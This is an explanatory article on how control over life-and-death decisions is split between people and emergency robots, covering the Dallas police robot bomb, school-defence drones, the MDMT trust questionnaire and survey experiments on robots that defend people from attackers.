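# Human and autonomous control of robots in life-and-death decisions, and public trust

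## Remote operation, supervision and autonomy

Emergency robots are robots used where someone's life is at immediate risk, as in rescue, medical response, policing or the defence of a person under attack. They include the tracked vehicles that bomb squads drive up to suspicious packages, search robots that crawl through collapsed buildings, and small drones that fly ahead of the police. Some move only when a distant operator controls them. Others can find their own way, and a few weapons can select a target and strike it without further instruction. How control is divided between people and machines affects who lives and dies. It may also affect public trust, meaning people's willingness to make themselves vulnerable to what a robot does.

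A killing in Dallas, Texas, made the subject widely known. On the night of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an Army veteran, shot dead five police officers at a protest march and then held out for hours inside a community college. Early the next morning, the police killed him with a pound of C-4, a plastic explosive, which a bomb-disposal robot had carried to a wall beside him. James (2016), in *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a briefing for the US Congress, noted reports that no police force had used a ground robot to kill a suspect before. Defense One's *What Happens When Your Bomb-Defusing Robot Becomes a Weapon* (2018) describes an earlier military case, in which soldiers in Iraq in the mid-2000s taped a mine to a small surveillance robot, sent it down an alley and killed a man.

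The Dallas plan began with a junior member of the chain of command. According to *Standoff* (Thompson, 2020), a book about the attack, Jeremy Borchardt, an explosives specialist on the SWAT team (the unit that handles sieges), proposed the robot bomb after considering the alternatives. Tear gas would probably bring Johnson out shooting, and many officers had no masks. Firing rifles through the wall would mean shooting blind, and the police were not sure they had cleared the building of students and teachers. The team had a robot that could hold a shotgun, but it moved so slowly that Johnson might disable it first, whereas a bomb only had to get close. Borchardt's sergeant, Josh Hertel, at first refused because the team normally used grams of explosive and nobody knew what a pound would do in a confined corridor. He then changed his mind and told the team to start building the bomb while the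 commanders' approval was still in doubt.

Police chief David Brown made the final decision. James recounts that Brown had ordered the team to find a way to "neutralize" Johnson without exposing more officers. Brown later said, "I approved it," in an interview reported by The Washington Times (2016). In Police Magazine's *Dallas Chief Details Why Gunman was Killed with Bomb, Dismisses Critics* (2016), he rejects the suggestion that gas would have been enough. More than a year later, a grand jury declined to charge the officers, according to CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*.

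The robot made no important decisions. It had a camera and an arm, and the police drove it by remote control. Scherer (2016), in *Op-ed* for the Future of Life Institute, pointed out that a human controlled every significant part of its movement, and compared the command that set off the bomb to a sniper pulling a trigger. Borchardt had posted another robot in the hallway as a sentry, and officers watched its video on a handheld monitor. People had improvised the "killer robot" of the headlines in an evening, and it was not very dependable. In body-camera footage described in Dallas Observer's *7 Years After the July 7 Police Attacks in Dallas* (2023), officers discuss a spare in case the robot "goes down again".

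Remote control removed the officers from physical danger but left the decision with the people who would have made it anyway. It is less clear whether distance changes what they decide. Scherer worries that force without risk to the user will become routine, but he also observes that an officer in a safe room has no reason to shoot out of fear for his own life. A post on the academic blog Duck of Minerva argues that this safety is unlikely to make a large difference, because the operator is still a frightened human being in the middle of a crisis. As evidence that remoteness makes killing easier, it cites experiments by the psychologist Joshua Greene in which 31% of people would push a man off a footbridge to save five others, 59% would do it with a switch, and 63% would do it with a switch from far away. However, almost all of this increase comes with the switch, and distance adds only four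 percentage points. The participants were also in no danger and under no time pressure, so the experiments are weak evidence of what a SWAT team will do.

### Four kinds of control

The response to an emergency can be divided into five steps: detecting that a person is there, identifying who they are and what condition they are in, choosing what to do, acting, and stopping if the action is going wrong. Remote operation, supervision and autonomy differ in whether a human or the robot decides at each step.

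In an imaginary rescue, a tracked robot with a lifting jack searches a collapsed building for survivors and finds a man whose legs are under a beam. Lifting the beam may free him, but it may also bring down the rubble above him.

In teleoperation, a distant person steers the robot and makes its decisions, while the robot provides the camera and motors. If a man is trapped under a beam, for example, the operator spots him on the video, judges how the beam has trapped him, decides to lift it, works the jack, and lowers the beam again if the rubble shifts.

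A robot with a human in the loop cannot take the critical action until a person approves it. In a collapsed building, for example, the robot may drive itself, detect a trapped man by his body heat and identify the beam pinning him. It then proposes lifting the beam, but does not lift it unless a rescue officer outside approves. The officer can also stop the lift while it is under way.

When the same officer is on the loop, the default is reversed, and the robot detects, identifies, chooses and lifts by itself unless she stops it. She watches and decides only whether to interrupt, so not interrupting counts as consent.

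A robot acts autonomously when it selects and carries out an action with no human decision between activation and the act. The officer switches the robot on and sends it in, and from then on the robot decides all five steps, including when to give up on the lift. People still decided a good deal by writing the software, setting its limits and picking the building, but they did so before anyone knew about this man.

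In the use-of-force case, an attacker with a rifle is in a school corridor, and a small drone can spray him with pepper gel, an irritant. The table shows who or what decides at each step.

| Step | Teleoperation | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Autonomous action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect a weapon | Operator, from the video | Robot | Robot | Robot |
| Identify the attacker | Operator | Robot; the approver can disagree | Robot; the supervisor can disagree | Robot |
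| Choose to spray | Operator | Approver, on the robot's proposal | Robot | Robot |
| Act: aim and spray | Operator | Robot, once it has approval | Robot, unless the supervisor intervenes | Robot |
| Stop | Operator | Approver, or a limit in the software | Supervisor, if quick enough, or a limit in the software | Robot, by a limit in the software |

These arrangements differ most when the radio link fails or the person is slow to respond. A teleoperated drone is then useless, and one that needs approval doesn't spray. A drone with a supervisor on the loop carries on, and is effectively autonomous while the link is down. It isn't obvious which failure is worse. Waiting may leave a gunman free to keep shooting, but a drone that acts without waiting may spray a teacher who has just wrestled the rifle away from him. In the collapsed building, the trapped man may die while the officer decides.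 Designers can also use hybrid control, which gives some decisions to the machine and others to a person, or shifts authority between them by rule.

The terms are looser in everyday use. Howard Chizeck, a University of Washington engineer whom WNPR interviewed about Dallas, grouped bomb-defusing robots and search and rescue robots together as "telerobots" with a human in the loop. A human has the final say both when steering a robot and when approving its proposals, but the two jobs differ. An operator who steers initiates every action and has to find the gunman or the survivor himself, while an approver reviews a proposal that the machine has already framed and may know little beyond what the machine shows her.

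### What "autonomy" measures

Roboticists mostly use "autonomy" to mean a robot's ability to run without an operator. Beer, Fisk and Rogers, in *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction*, define it as the extent to which a robot can carry out its own processes and operations without external control. They divide the continuum from teleoperated to fully autonomous robots into ten points. Their framework is for service robots, including search and rescue machines, and mainly for one person working with one robot. They argue that designers should ask what a robot ought to do and to what extent, rather than what it is able to do, and should weigh the level of autonomy against factors such as how critical the task is and who is accountable for it.

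Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reject the assumption that the robot takes over whatever the human gives up, which is easy to make when autonomy is placed on a single scale. They read 500 research articles on human-robot interaction that mentioned autonomy and found that 238 used the word only as a label, as in "autonomous vehicle". Another 235 stated or implied a definition, and in 178 articles autonomy meant the operator's absence. Their taxonomy has six forms of autonomy, two of which matter most here. Operational autonomy is the degree to which the human operator is uninvolved while the robot runs. Intentional autonomy is the degree to which the robot pursues goals during that time.

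Operational and intentional autonomy can vary separately. A teleoperated robot is low on both, since it would do nothing without its operator. A drone swarm is typically low on operational autonomy because it keeps its operator busy, but high on intentional autonomy because it also does a lot of goal-directed work itself. When robot and human both contribute to the goal, Kim and colleagues call this shared autonomy. Their other forms are non-deterministic autonomy, which concerns how far people determine the robot's behaviour before it runs, and cognitive and physical autonomy, which concern how autonomy shows in what the robot does.

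Kim and colleagues point to one study in which more autonomy increased people's trust in a robot and another in which it reduced their trust. They suggest that both can be right, because the first appears to have measured how much a human intervened and the second how sophisticated the robot's thinking was. A finding that people distrust "autonomous" robots is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers changed.

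How much an operator does during a mission is a poor guide to who decides on the act that kills or saves someone. A robot might drive itself around a building for an hour and then wait two seconds for an operator's yes or no. Measured by operator involvement, this robot is highly autonomous, but it has no authority over the life-and-death decision. Conversely, an operator could steer a robot by hand to a doorway and leave it there with a weapon that fires by itself at anyone who comes out holding a gun.

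A robot can move on its own without being authorised to make life-and-death decisions, as iRobot's products illustrate. The company made both the Roomba, a household vacuum cleaner that Kim and colleagues use as an example of full operational autonomy, and the PackBot, a military robot that soldiers steered toward roadside bombs with something like a games controller. Defense One explains that the company based its early robots on the idea that independent movement needs very little intelligence: one subsystem drives the robot forward, and another overrides it when an obstacle appears. Neither involves a judgement about a human being. A later PackBot can work without an operator, and its makers have simulated sending it into buildings to map rooms and mark the location of radiation or an enemy fighter, but people decide how to respond. Israel's Harpy, by contrast, is authorised to attack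 the foreign radars it identifies.

Helen Greiner, who co-founded iRobot, and the US defence officials in the same article find it morally acceptable for a robot to kill on a person's order, however far away that person is, but object to a robot that decides to kill. Under this position, only the decision to kill must be a person's, and the robot could have a good deal of independence in everything leading up to it.

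### Harming, rescuing and choosing whom to help first

Decisions also differ in what they do to the people affected. In a decision to harm, the robot acts against someone to end a threat, and it may target the wrong person or use more force than the threat requires. A decision to rescue is meant to help the person, and it goes wrong when the robot fails to save him or makes his injuries worse. A decision to prioritise arises when more people need help than the robot can help at once. Suppose the collapsed building holds a second survivor, a child two rooms further on, and there is only one jack. The robot could do everything right for the man under the beam while the child dies waiting, and no single act would appear to have caused the child's death.

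Real emergencies combine decisions to harm, to rescue and to prioritise. The Dallas police said in a statement carried by 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016) that they had used the explosive "to save the lives of officers and citizens". A robot that defends someone under attack harms one person to rescue another. The same robot may also be used for both tasks separately. Hartman (2026), in *Photos*, covered a drill at a Texas high school in which remotely piloted drones scouted for threats, took medical supplies to actors playing the injured, and distracted or incapacitated a pretend gunman. If only one drone can reach both the gunman and a bleeding pupil, its pilot has to decide whether to stop the gunman or help the pupil first.

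A person can consistently want different levels of human control for different kinds of decision. Someone might be happy for a drone to drop a tourniquet beside a casualty without human approval, insist that a person approve any use of force, and be undecided about whether a person or a robot should rank the wounded. Evidence about one kind of decision therefore doesn't easily carry over to another. For example, people's reactions to a robot that strikes an attacker are weak evidence of how they would react to a robot that passes over one patient to reach another.

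### Emergency robots in use

Police have used remotely controlled ground robots routinely for years. James cites 479 bomb-disposal robots that the US Defense Department passed to law enforcement agencies between 2006 and 2014, and says they are usually used to survey crime scenes, help in hostage negotiations and defuse bombs. Armed use did not spread as some had feared after Dallas. The Dallas Observer reported in 2023 that armed use had produced little further news, partly because the robots are expensive (two nearby cities had paid between $160,000 and $280,000) and partly because few situations call for blowing one up. The Dallas police told the paper that it remained an option. Drones are also spreading through public programmes. In October 2025 Police Magazine reported that Ohio would spend two years equipping municipalities with drones for first responders, training the crews and enabling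 flights beyond the pilot's line of sight.

The newest case is Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, that makes a drone system for stopping school shootings. The drones are kept in boxes inside the school and flown by pilots in Austin. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reported in May that eight schools in Florida and Georgia planned to try the system with state money, beginning with 39 drones at Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 students. Progress has been slower than the company hoped. Hartman wrote in March that three Florida schools should have the system running by the end of that month. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reported that by 14 October Deltona's drones were live, but those of at least five other schools in the trial were not. Nobody has yet used the system in a real shooting.

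People make the decisions at every step. According to Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings*, a staff member who sees a weapon presses a panic button, and a "threat tracker" in Austin then finds and follows the suspect while a colleague picks the best camera views. NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters* reports that a commander loads the school's map and issues a flight plan, and the pilots launch the drones. The company's director of tactical operations told Geo News in *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that operators would talk through the drone's radio to a child who was only carrying a gun, but would go straight to ramming or pepper gel if someone was already shooting.

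Roebuck reports that the company asks the police for permission before its pilots use force, but will not wait for an answer in an emergency. This is an agreement between two groups of people and does not prevent the drone from spraying without approval, so the system is still teleoperated rather than human-in-the-loop. The company may want the emergency exception because it aims to respond within five seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60, whereas the police in Dallas had hours in which to argue. These figures are targets, and the 25 demonstrations the company had given by March are poor evidence that pilots could meet them in a building full of fleeing children. Kenneth Trump, a school security consultant interviewed by Straight Arrow, sees too many variables and a high risk of unintended consequences.

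Bill King, one of the company's founders, told Geo News that he often has to answer whether artificial intelligence flies the drones, and that people are reassured to learn it does not. His remark is a seller's impression of his customers and does not explain why they are reassured. They may think a human pilot is more skilful than a computer, kinder, or easier to hold to account.

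## What people judge when they trust a robot with a life

Parents who feel better about a school's drone after learning that a person flies it may be more willing to let it fly near their children, or they may just think better of its skill or intentions. Some might follow its instructions in an emergency, and some might vote to pay for it. Surveys and news reports tend to call all of these different reactions trust, but evidence about one may not hold for another.

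*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), a paper about managers and employees, defines trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to someone because she expects him to do something that matters to her, whether or not she can monitor or control him. Perceived trustworthiness means the qualities she ascribes to him, which may or may not persuade her to take the risk. For an emergency robot, the main ones are competence (having the skill the task demands), reliability (performing consistently and without failure), benevolence (being disposed to act for the good of those affected) and transparency (how far people can see what the robot is doing, why, and who controls it). Reliance is actually following or using the robot. Support for a policy is the view that a police force, hospital or school should use such robots, on other people as well as oneself.

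Suppose a robot is leading guests to an exit in a burning hotel. One woman thinks the robot is badly made and may be heading towards the flames, but she follows it because its lamp is the only thing she can see through the smoke. She relies on the robot without trusting it. Mayer and colleagues observe the same kind of reliance at work, where people cooperate with colleagues they distrust because they have no alternative or because a manager would punish any betrayal. The woman's neighbour trusts the robot but doesn't end up relying on it, because a firefighter reaches him first.

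A third guest considers the robot skilled and well-meaning, and therefore trustworthy, but still doesn't trust it enough to let it lead his daughter away. Mayer and colleagues would partly explain this by his low propensity to trust, a stable trait that makes some people slower than others to take a risk on anyone.

People's reliance on a robot also does not always match how trustworthy they think it is. In *Who Should I Believe?*, Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) showed 176 people a video in which a home healthcare robot tells a user to take her medicine at 4 pm, although she remembers 5 pm. Asked to put themselves in the user's place, 113 chose the robot's time and 53 chose the remembered one. Some chose the robot's time even though they suspected a malfunction or thought that someone had altered its data. The participants did not take any medicine, so the study measured only what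 they said they would do.

Support for a policy can differ from all three. A guest who trusts the robot may oppose a law that lets hotels install it, because she expects them to dismiss their night staff. Another guest may think the robot is mediocre but support the law because his hotel has no night staff. The woman who followed the lamp may later campaign against such robots. In research on public institutions, *The dimensionality of trust relevant constructs in four institutional domains* similarly lists willingness to support an institution separately from perceptions of its competence, benevolence and integrity.

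Most researchers ask people about trust rather than watch what they do. Rezaei Khavas (2021), in *A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, warns that people report more trust in imagined situations than they show when the risk is real. Researchers who watch behaviour avoid that problem, but they have to decide which behaviour counts as trust. An observer in the hotel, for example, would count the woman behind the lamp as trusting.

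Whether people appear to trust a robot or a human more can depend on how trust is measured. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), participants relied on a robot partner 28% of the time and on a human partner 22% of the time. They rated the human higher on trust during the task (3.66 against 3.30), but rated the robot higher on a longer questionnaire afterwards (3.87 against 3.31). With only 33 or 34 people per group and wide variation within each, the changes in ranking may be due to chance.

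### Ability, benevolence and integrity

Mayer and colleagues divide trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability is competence in a particular domain, so a good surgeon may be a poor driver. Benevolence is how much the trusting person believes the other wants to do her good. Integrity is adherence to principles she finds acceptable.

Benevolence and integrity can conflict in an emergency. A paramedic who treats his own brother before a more badly injured stranger is benevolent towards the brother, but he breaks the rule of treating the worst injured first. Similarly, a robot that sprays an attacker to protect a teacher acts for the teacher's good and against the attacker's. A benevolence rating therefore depends on whose good the rater has in mind.

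The model needs some changes to fit robots. Rezaei Khavas explains that research on automation focused on how well a system performs, since a machine without motives could hardly betray anyone, while research on trust between people focused on moral qualities. Research on robots has drawn on both, which is why it treats reliability as a separate quality. Mayer and colleagues had distinguished predictability from trust. Their example is a boss who always punishes people for bringing him bad news. His staff can predict this, so they keep bad news to themselves.

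It is less clear whether benevolence and integrity apply to a robot. Mayer and colleagues meant their definition of trust for cases where the trusting person sees the other party as acting with volition. Few people see volition in a bomb-disposal robot that stops when its operator lets go of the stick, but more might see it in a robot that talks to survivors and chooses which of them to help.

### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

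The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT) is a questionnaire that Daniel Ullman and Bertram Malle developed at Brown University. It covers both traditions, with items on performance and morality. The first version had 16 items in four subscales. The second version added a benevolence subscale and changed some of the other items, and it has 20 items in five subscales. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (Ren and Belpaeme, 2024) lists all 20.

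| Factor | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance trust | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

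People rate the robot on each item from 0 ("not at all") to 7 ("very"), or answer "Does Not Fit" if the item doesn't seem to apply to the robot. The scoring instructions in *MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) treat "Does Not Fit" as missing and average the remaining items. If someone gives a rescue robot 2 for "considerate" and 4 for "has goodwill", and marks "kind" and "benevolent" as not fitting, the benevolence score is 3, rather than the 1.5 it would be if the missing answers counted as zeros.

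This is sensible, but it affects what a group average means. If half the participants answer "Does Not Fit" to every benevolence item, the average comes entirely from the other half, who may be more inclined to see a robot as a moral being. A study that reports a benevolence score of 5 but not how many people answered "Does Not Fit" omits much of the result.

Malle and Ullman (2023) make clear in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* that the MDMT, despite its name, measures perceived trustworthiness. They started with 62 words and phrases from dictionaries and earlier research. They expected people's ratings of these to form two groups, one about capacity and one about morality, but found four. For the second version, Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 terms into two to six unlabelled groups. Almost three quarters used at least four groups, and the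 names they most often gave the groups matched the four earlier dimensions plus benevolence.

People distinguish more kinds of trustworthiness when they sort words than when they judge robots. Malle and Ullman report that scores on the subscales usually rise and fall together, with correlations often above 0.5, and that statistical analysis tends to find only two factors, performance and morality. People who rate a robot as more benevolent may therefore also see it as more ethical and more candid, even if they have learned nothing about its ethics or candour.

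In an earlier experiment, reported in *Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust*, Ullman and Malle gave 798 people short written descriptions of robots in important jobs, such as choosing airport passengers for full-body searches. Participants rated the robot, read that its behaviour had changed, and rated it again. In one version, the robot had completed its task 7 times in 10, and its record then rose to 10 in 10 or fell to 4 in 10. In another, it began to disregard the airport's procedures. Both changes affected the ratings, but ratings of reliability and capability changed together, as did ratings of ethics and sincerity. In the version meant to vary capability, the robot chose passengers either by itself or only after a supervisor prompted it, and this made almost no difference to the ratings. Ullman and Malle had assumed that needing a supervisor would look like a lack of ability,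 but participants apparently disagreed or didn't care.

Ullman's later dissertation found a cleaner separation. Malle and Ullman report that information about an agent's kindness changed its benevolence score more than its other scores. They also say the questionnaire still needs testing against established standards, which research on robots largely lacks. *Multdimensional Measure of Trust* (2024), an entry in the HRI Scale Database, an online catalogue of robot questionnaires, found only 23% of the documentation it looks for in the 2023 paper, though it notes that much of the rest is in the dissertation. *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) raises the more basic objection that a scale that works for sentences about robots may not work when people deal with a robot.

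### When the qualities conflict

A search robot may be excellent at detecting body heat through rubble but break down on every fifth outing. It is competent but unreliable, and a rescue team can plan around this by bringing a second robot, as the Dallas officers considered doing. A robot that always searches the left side of a building and always misses the people on the right is harder to score. It deserves high marks for "predictable" and "consistent" but a low one for "dependable", and because all three belong to the reliable subscale, it would get a middling average that describes it badly.

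A benevolent but incompetent robot might put the trapped man's welfare first and still crush his legs by lifting the wrong end of the beam. Good intentions earn people some forgiveness for a mistake, but they don't make the man's injuries less severe. A competent robot with bad aims may be worse if it carries a weapon, because its skill makes it more dangerous. A robot that scores 7 for competence and 1 for benevolence has the same average as one that scores 1 and 7, so nobody should use the average to choose between them.

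Transparency can give people good reason to stop trusting a robot. If the hotel robot announced that it would lead out guests before cleaners because the hotel's insurer pays more for guests, everyone could see what it was doing and why. A cleaner could fairly rate it 7 for "candid" and 0 for "ethical", and would be foolish to wait for its help.

The MDMT's transparent subscale covers only part of what transparency means here. Its other three items, "genuine", "sincere" and "candid", are close to honesty. A survivor could find a robot's voice sincere without knowing whether the speaker is a computer or a fire officer a mile away.

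### Whose benevolence?

When a human steers the robot, benevolence can refer to the machine, the operator or the institution behind them. If a pupil sees a school drone spray an attacker and is then asked in a questionnaire whether the drone is kind, it isn't obvious whom she should rate. A pilot decided to spray, his company set the rules he follows, and the school agreed to have the system. In Dallas, someone asked about the robot's goodwill would have had to consider Chief Brown, who approved its use.

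*Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (Chita-Tegmark and colleagues, 2021) asked people about a robot that guides an evacuation from a fire. Some said that words such as "principled" and "benevolent" did not apply to it. Others gave the words a new meaning or rated the programmer instead, reasoning that "Robots are only as good as their creator." An answer in the middle of the scale may also mean that the person could not rate the item.

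People can rate a robot's moral trustworthiness on behaviour that a hidden operator produced. In *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), a person controlled a small humanoid robot from out of sight, a common laboratory method. After the robot did something meant to damage trust, its moral trust score fell sharply, while its performance trust score showed no statistically significant change. Technical faults left usable data from only 14 participants, so the difference between the two results is uncertain.

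People consider causes outside the robot when it gives them a reason to. When the healthcare robot in the study by Wang and colleagues only stated the medication time, about 5% of participants thought the most likely explanation for the discrepancy was that another person had changed its information. The share was 35% when the robot explained itself and showed its records. Its explanation mentioned an iPad and a shared family account, which strongly suggested that someone else in the household had made the change.

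The institution matters because it writes the rules and chooses the operators. A resident may think the officer flying a police drone is decent and still expect the department to use drones mainly against people like her. Trust in an institution rests on much the same qualities as trust in a person. Kasperson, Golding and Tuler, quoted in the *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)*, define both kinds of trust as expecting others to be "competent, predictable, and caring".

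A higher benevolence score for a human-controlled robot than for an autonomous one is ambiguous. People may think human control makes the robot act more kindly, or they may be rating a person in one case and a machine in the other. They may also accept a supervised robot without trusting it, because they trust the person who would stop it. Mayer and colleagues point out that strong external controls can make someone's behaviour predictable, and that people may withdraw their cooperation once the controls are gone. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by asking separate questions about the robot, its operator and the organisation, and by reporting how many people thought each question did not fit.

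### Calibrated trust

Rezaei Khavas, Ahmadzadeh and Robinette (2020), in *Modeling Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, argue that designers should calibrate people's trust to how well the robot performs rather than maximise it. Too much trust leads to misuse, in which people accept whatever the robot proposes, and too little leads to disuse, in which they reject help that would have worked.

Suppose the burning hotel has 100 guests in clear air and 100 in smoke. The robot would lead 90 of the guests in clear air to safety but only 50 of those in smoke, because smoke blocks its sensors. If the guests found their own way out, 60 in each group would reach safety.

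| What guests believe about the robot | What they do | Survivors out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| It succeeds 40% of the time everywhere | All go alone | 60 + 60 = 120 |
| It succeeds 90% of the time everywhere | All follow it | 90 + 50 = 140 |
| It succeeds 70% of the time everywhere | All follow it | 90 + 50 = 140 |
| It succeeds 90% of the time in clear air and 50% in smoke | Follow it in clear air, go alone in smoke | 90 + 60 = 150 |

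Guests who believe the robot succeeds 70% of the time are exactly right about the average, but they do no better than those who believe it succeeds 90% of the time. Their trust doesn't match the robot's record in smoke, where following it leads to ten deaths. To do better, they need to know when the robot fails as well as how often.

The MDMT cannot show by itself whether trust is calibrated. A score of 5 out of 7 for "reliable" does not mean a 71% success rate, so there is no correct score to compare it with. Researchers can check whether scores rise and fall with the robot's performance, or compare what people do with what would have served them best. Calibration is even harder to check for benevolence, which has no success rate. Researchers can count how often a robot harms the wrong person, but they can't tell from the count whether the cause was poor aim, a callous operator or a bad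 rule.

Calibration also requires a record of performance in real emergencies, which the school drones do not yet have.

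## Experiments on robots that defend a person under attack

There is no record of robots defending people in real attacks, so researchers have shown people videos of imaginary ones. Roboticists at Halmstad University in Sweden and a research institute in Kyoto have run a series of these experiments. They first varied the robot's body and the force it used, and later studied whether it mattered if a person controlled it.

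### Robot self-defence

In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) define robot self-defence as a robot's use of force to protect a person in its care from an attacker, when the danger is immediate and there is no safe way to retreat. They exclude robots that fight back to protect themselves, since an owner can repair or replace a robot.

The conditions come from the rules for human self-defence, which also limit the defender to the force needed to remove the threat. The rule about retreat is stricter than the law in much of the United States. Cooney and colleagues count 28 states that do not require people to retreat from a place where they have a right to be. In one of those states, a woman who hit an attacker in a car park might be acting lawfully even if she could have walked away, but a robot that hit him for her in the same situation would fall outside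 the definition.

Cooney and colleagues are thinking mainly of care robots, cleaning robots and self-driving cars rather than police robots. They want these machines to share the duty to help that we expect of people, because one may be nearby when the police are not. Their example is Kitty Genovese, who was stabbed to death in a crowded residential area in 1964. She cried for help for over half an hour, but her neighbours did not hear, ignored her or misunderstood.

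Such a robot might spend 99% of its time cleaning and defend someone once or twice in its working life. That makes it harder to choose how to control it than the school drones, because few building owners would pay a pilot to monitor each cleaning robot. Cooney and colleagues mention a cheaper option, in which one operator looks after several robots and takes over only when one of them detects a threat.

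### The survey in Japan and the United States

*Robot Self-defense* (Duarte, Shiomi and colleagues, 2022) describes the first experiment in the series, which took place in Japan. Cooney and colleagues extended it with new participants from the United States, using the same videos. The Japanese results in the two papers therefore probably don't independently confirm each other.

Cooney and colleagues expected Americans to be more accepting than Japanese people of robot defenders, especially lethal ones, because the United States has more violent crime and many more guns. They cite an American homicide rate about 18 times Japan's.

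The analysis covered answers from 299 people in Japan and 249 in the United States. Each person watched eight animations, each eight seconds long, in random order. In each animation, an attacker on the left of the screen attacks a victim on the right, and a defender comes in from the bottom to stop the attack. The defender is a man, a humanoid robot or a self-driving car. After each animation, participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that they could accept the defender's actions.

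The videos did not cover every combination of defender, attacker and force, but ten pairs of videos differ in only one respect and provide the most informative comparisons. In the table, "no clear difference" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Comparison | More acceptable in Japan | More acceptable in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A man or a humanoid robot pushes a human attacker | The man | No clear difference |
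| A man or a self-driving car pushes a human attacker | The man | The man |
| A humanoid robot or a self-driving car pushes a human attacker | The humanoid | The humanoid |
| A man or a humanoid robot pushes a robot attacker | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| A man pushes a human or a robot attacker | Pushing the robot | No clear difference |
| A humanoid robot pushes a human or a robot attacker | Pushing the robot | No clear difference |
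| A humanoid robot pushes a human attacker who is using non-lethal or lethal force | Pushing the lethal attacker | No clear difference |
| A humanoid robot shoots or pushes a lethal attacker | Pushing | Pushing |
| A humanoid robot shoots or disarms a lethal attacker | Disarming | Disarming |
| A humanoid robot pushes or disarms a lethal attacker | Disarming | No clear difference |

Average acceptance of the defenders fell below the midpoint of the scale only once, for the self-driving car in Japan. Acceptance depended much more on which video people watched than on which country they lived in. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside what the other factors explain, was 0.170 for the video and 0.007 for the country. It was 0.073 for the interaction between them, meaning people in the two countries ranked the videos somewhat differently.

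The Japanese participants preferred a man to a humanoid robot as the defender when the attacker was human, but showed no clear preference when the attacker was a robot. This suggests that they had little objection to robots as defenders but were uneasy about a robot using force on a person. Their unease was mild and depended on what the attacker was doing, since they rated the same robot's push higher when the attack was lethal, as one would expect from the ordinary rules of self-defence.

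Participants in both countries liked the robot that shot the attacker less than the one that pushed him. No video showed a man shooting an attacker, so this result doesn't establish that people object specifically to robots killing. The participants may have disliked the shooting whoever did it, especially as they had also seen a robot stop a lethal attack without a gun.

Some separate evidence suggests that people judge force by robots more harshly than force by humans. Bartneck and Keijsers (2020), in *The morality of abusing a robot*, showed participants 16 clips of people abusing either a human or a robot. They found no significant difference in how immoral the abuse seemed, but participants judged a robot that fought back more harshly than a human who did. Those robots were protecting themselves, though, and someone who thinks a robot has no life worth defending could object to that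 and still welcome a robot that protects a child.

### Differences between the two countries

The Americans were more accepting than the Japanese of all three defenders that pushed a human attacker in a non-lethal fight, and of the humanoid that used a gun. The Japanese were more accepting of the humanoid that pushed or disarmed a lethal attacker. Cooney and colleagues concluded that these results partly supported their prediction about robot defenders and supported their prediction about lethal force.

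The same results could also arise if the Americans distinguished less between the videos. They gave higher ratings than the Japanese to the four videos that were least acceptable in Japan, about the same ratings to the next two, and lower ratings to the two most acceptable. The Americans' ratings therefore varied less across the eight videos, and their greater acceptance of a lethal robot may be part of that pattern.

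A flat set of ratings could reflect either real attitudes or inattention. Cooney and colleagues excluded participants who skipped questions or gave the same answer to every question, which removed 58 of the 307 Americans but only 5 of the 304 Japanese. This filter would miss someone who rushed through the survey alternating between 5 and 6, and enough such participants would flatten the American averages regardless of what Americans think of robots.

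The samples differed in other ways too. A recruiting agency found the Japanese participants, and the Americans came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About 69% of the Americans were men, compared with 48% of the Japanese, and the Americans were on average six years younger. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that men tend to be more in favour of firearms and the use of force. They also don't know which states the Americans lived in, and attitudes to guns and self-defence vary widely within the country. The comparison is a reasonable first look at the two groups, but a weak basis for designing different robots for Japan and the United States.

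### Teleoperated and autonomous defenders

Cooney and colleagues did not vary who controlled the robot. They left that question for future work, along with how people feel about a robot that tries to defend someone and fails. Duarte and colleagues studied both questions in a 2023 experiment in which 180 people watched six videos. Participants accepted a teleoperated robot more than an autonomous one, and found it more acceptable for a robot to try to help and fail than to only watch.

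The preference for teleoperation fits the school drone company's impression that parents are relieved to hear of a human pilot. People may still accept an autonomous defender, since the average rating of every humanoid defender in the two-country survey was at or above the midpoint.

The result about failure suggests that people give a robot credit for its apparent intentions as well as for its success. How much credit they give depends on the kind of failure. If people tolerate a robot that arrives too late and leaves the victim no worse off, that is poor evidence that they would tolerate one that knocks her to the ground in front of her attacker.

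Cooney and colleagues suggest that a robot could also call the police, sound a siren, flash lights, record the attack, or try to calm or distract the attacker, rather than use force or only watch. Some people who prefer a failed attempt to use force over passive watching may prefer a siren to both, particularly if the robot is autonomous and they doubt its judgement about whom to hit.

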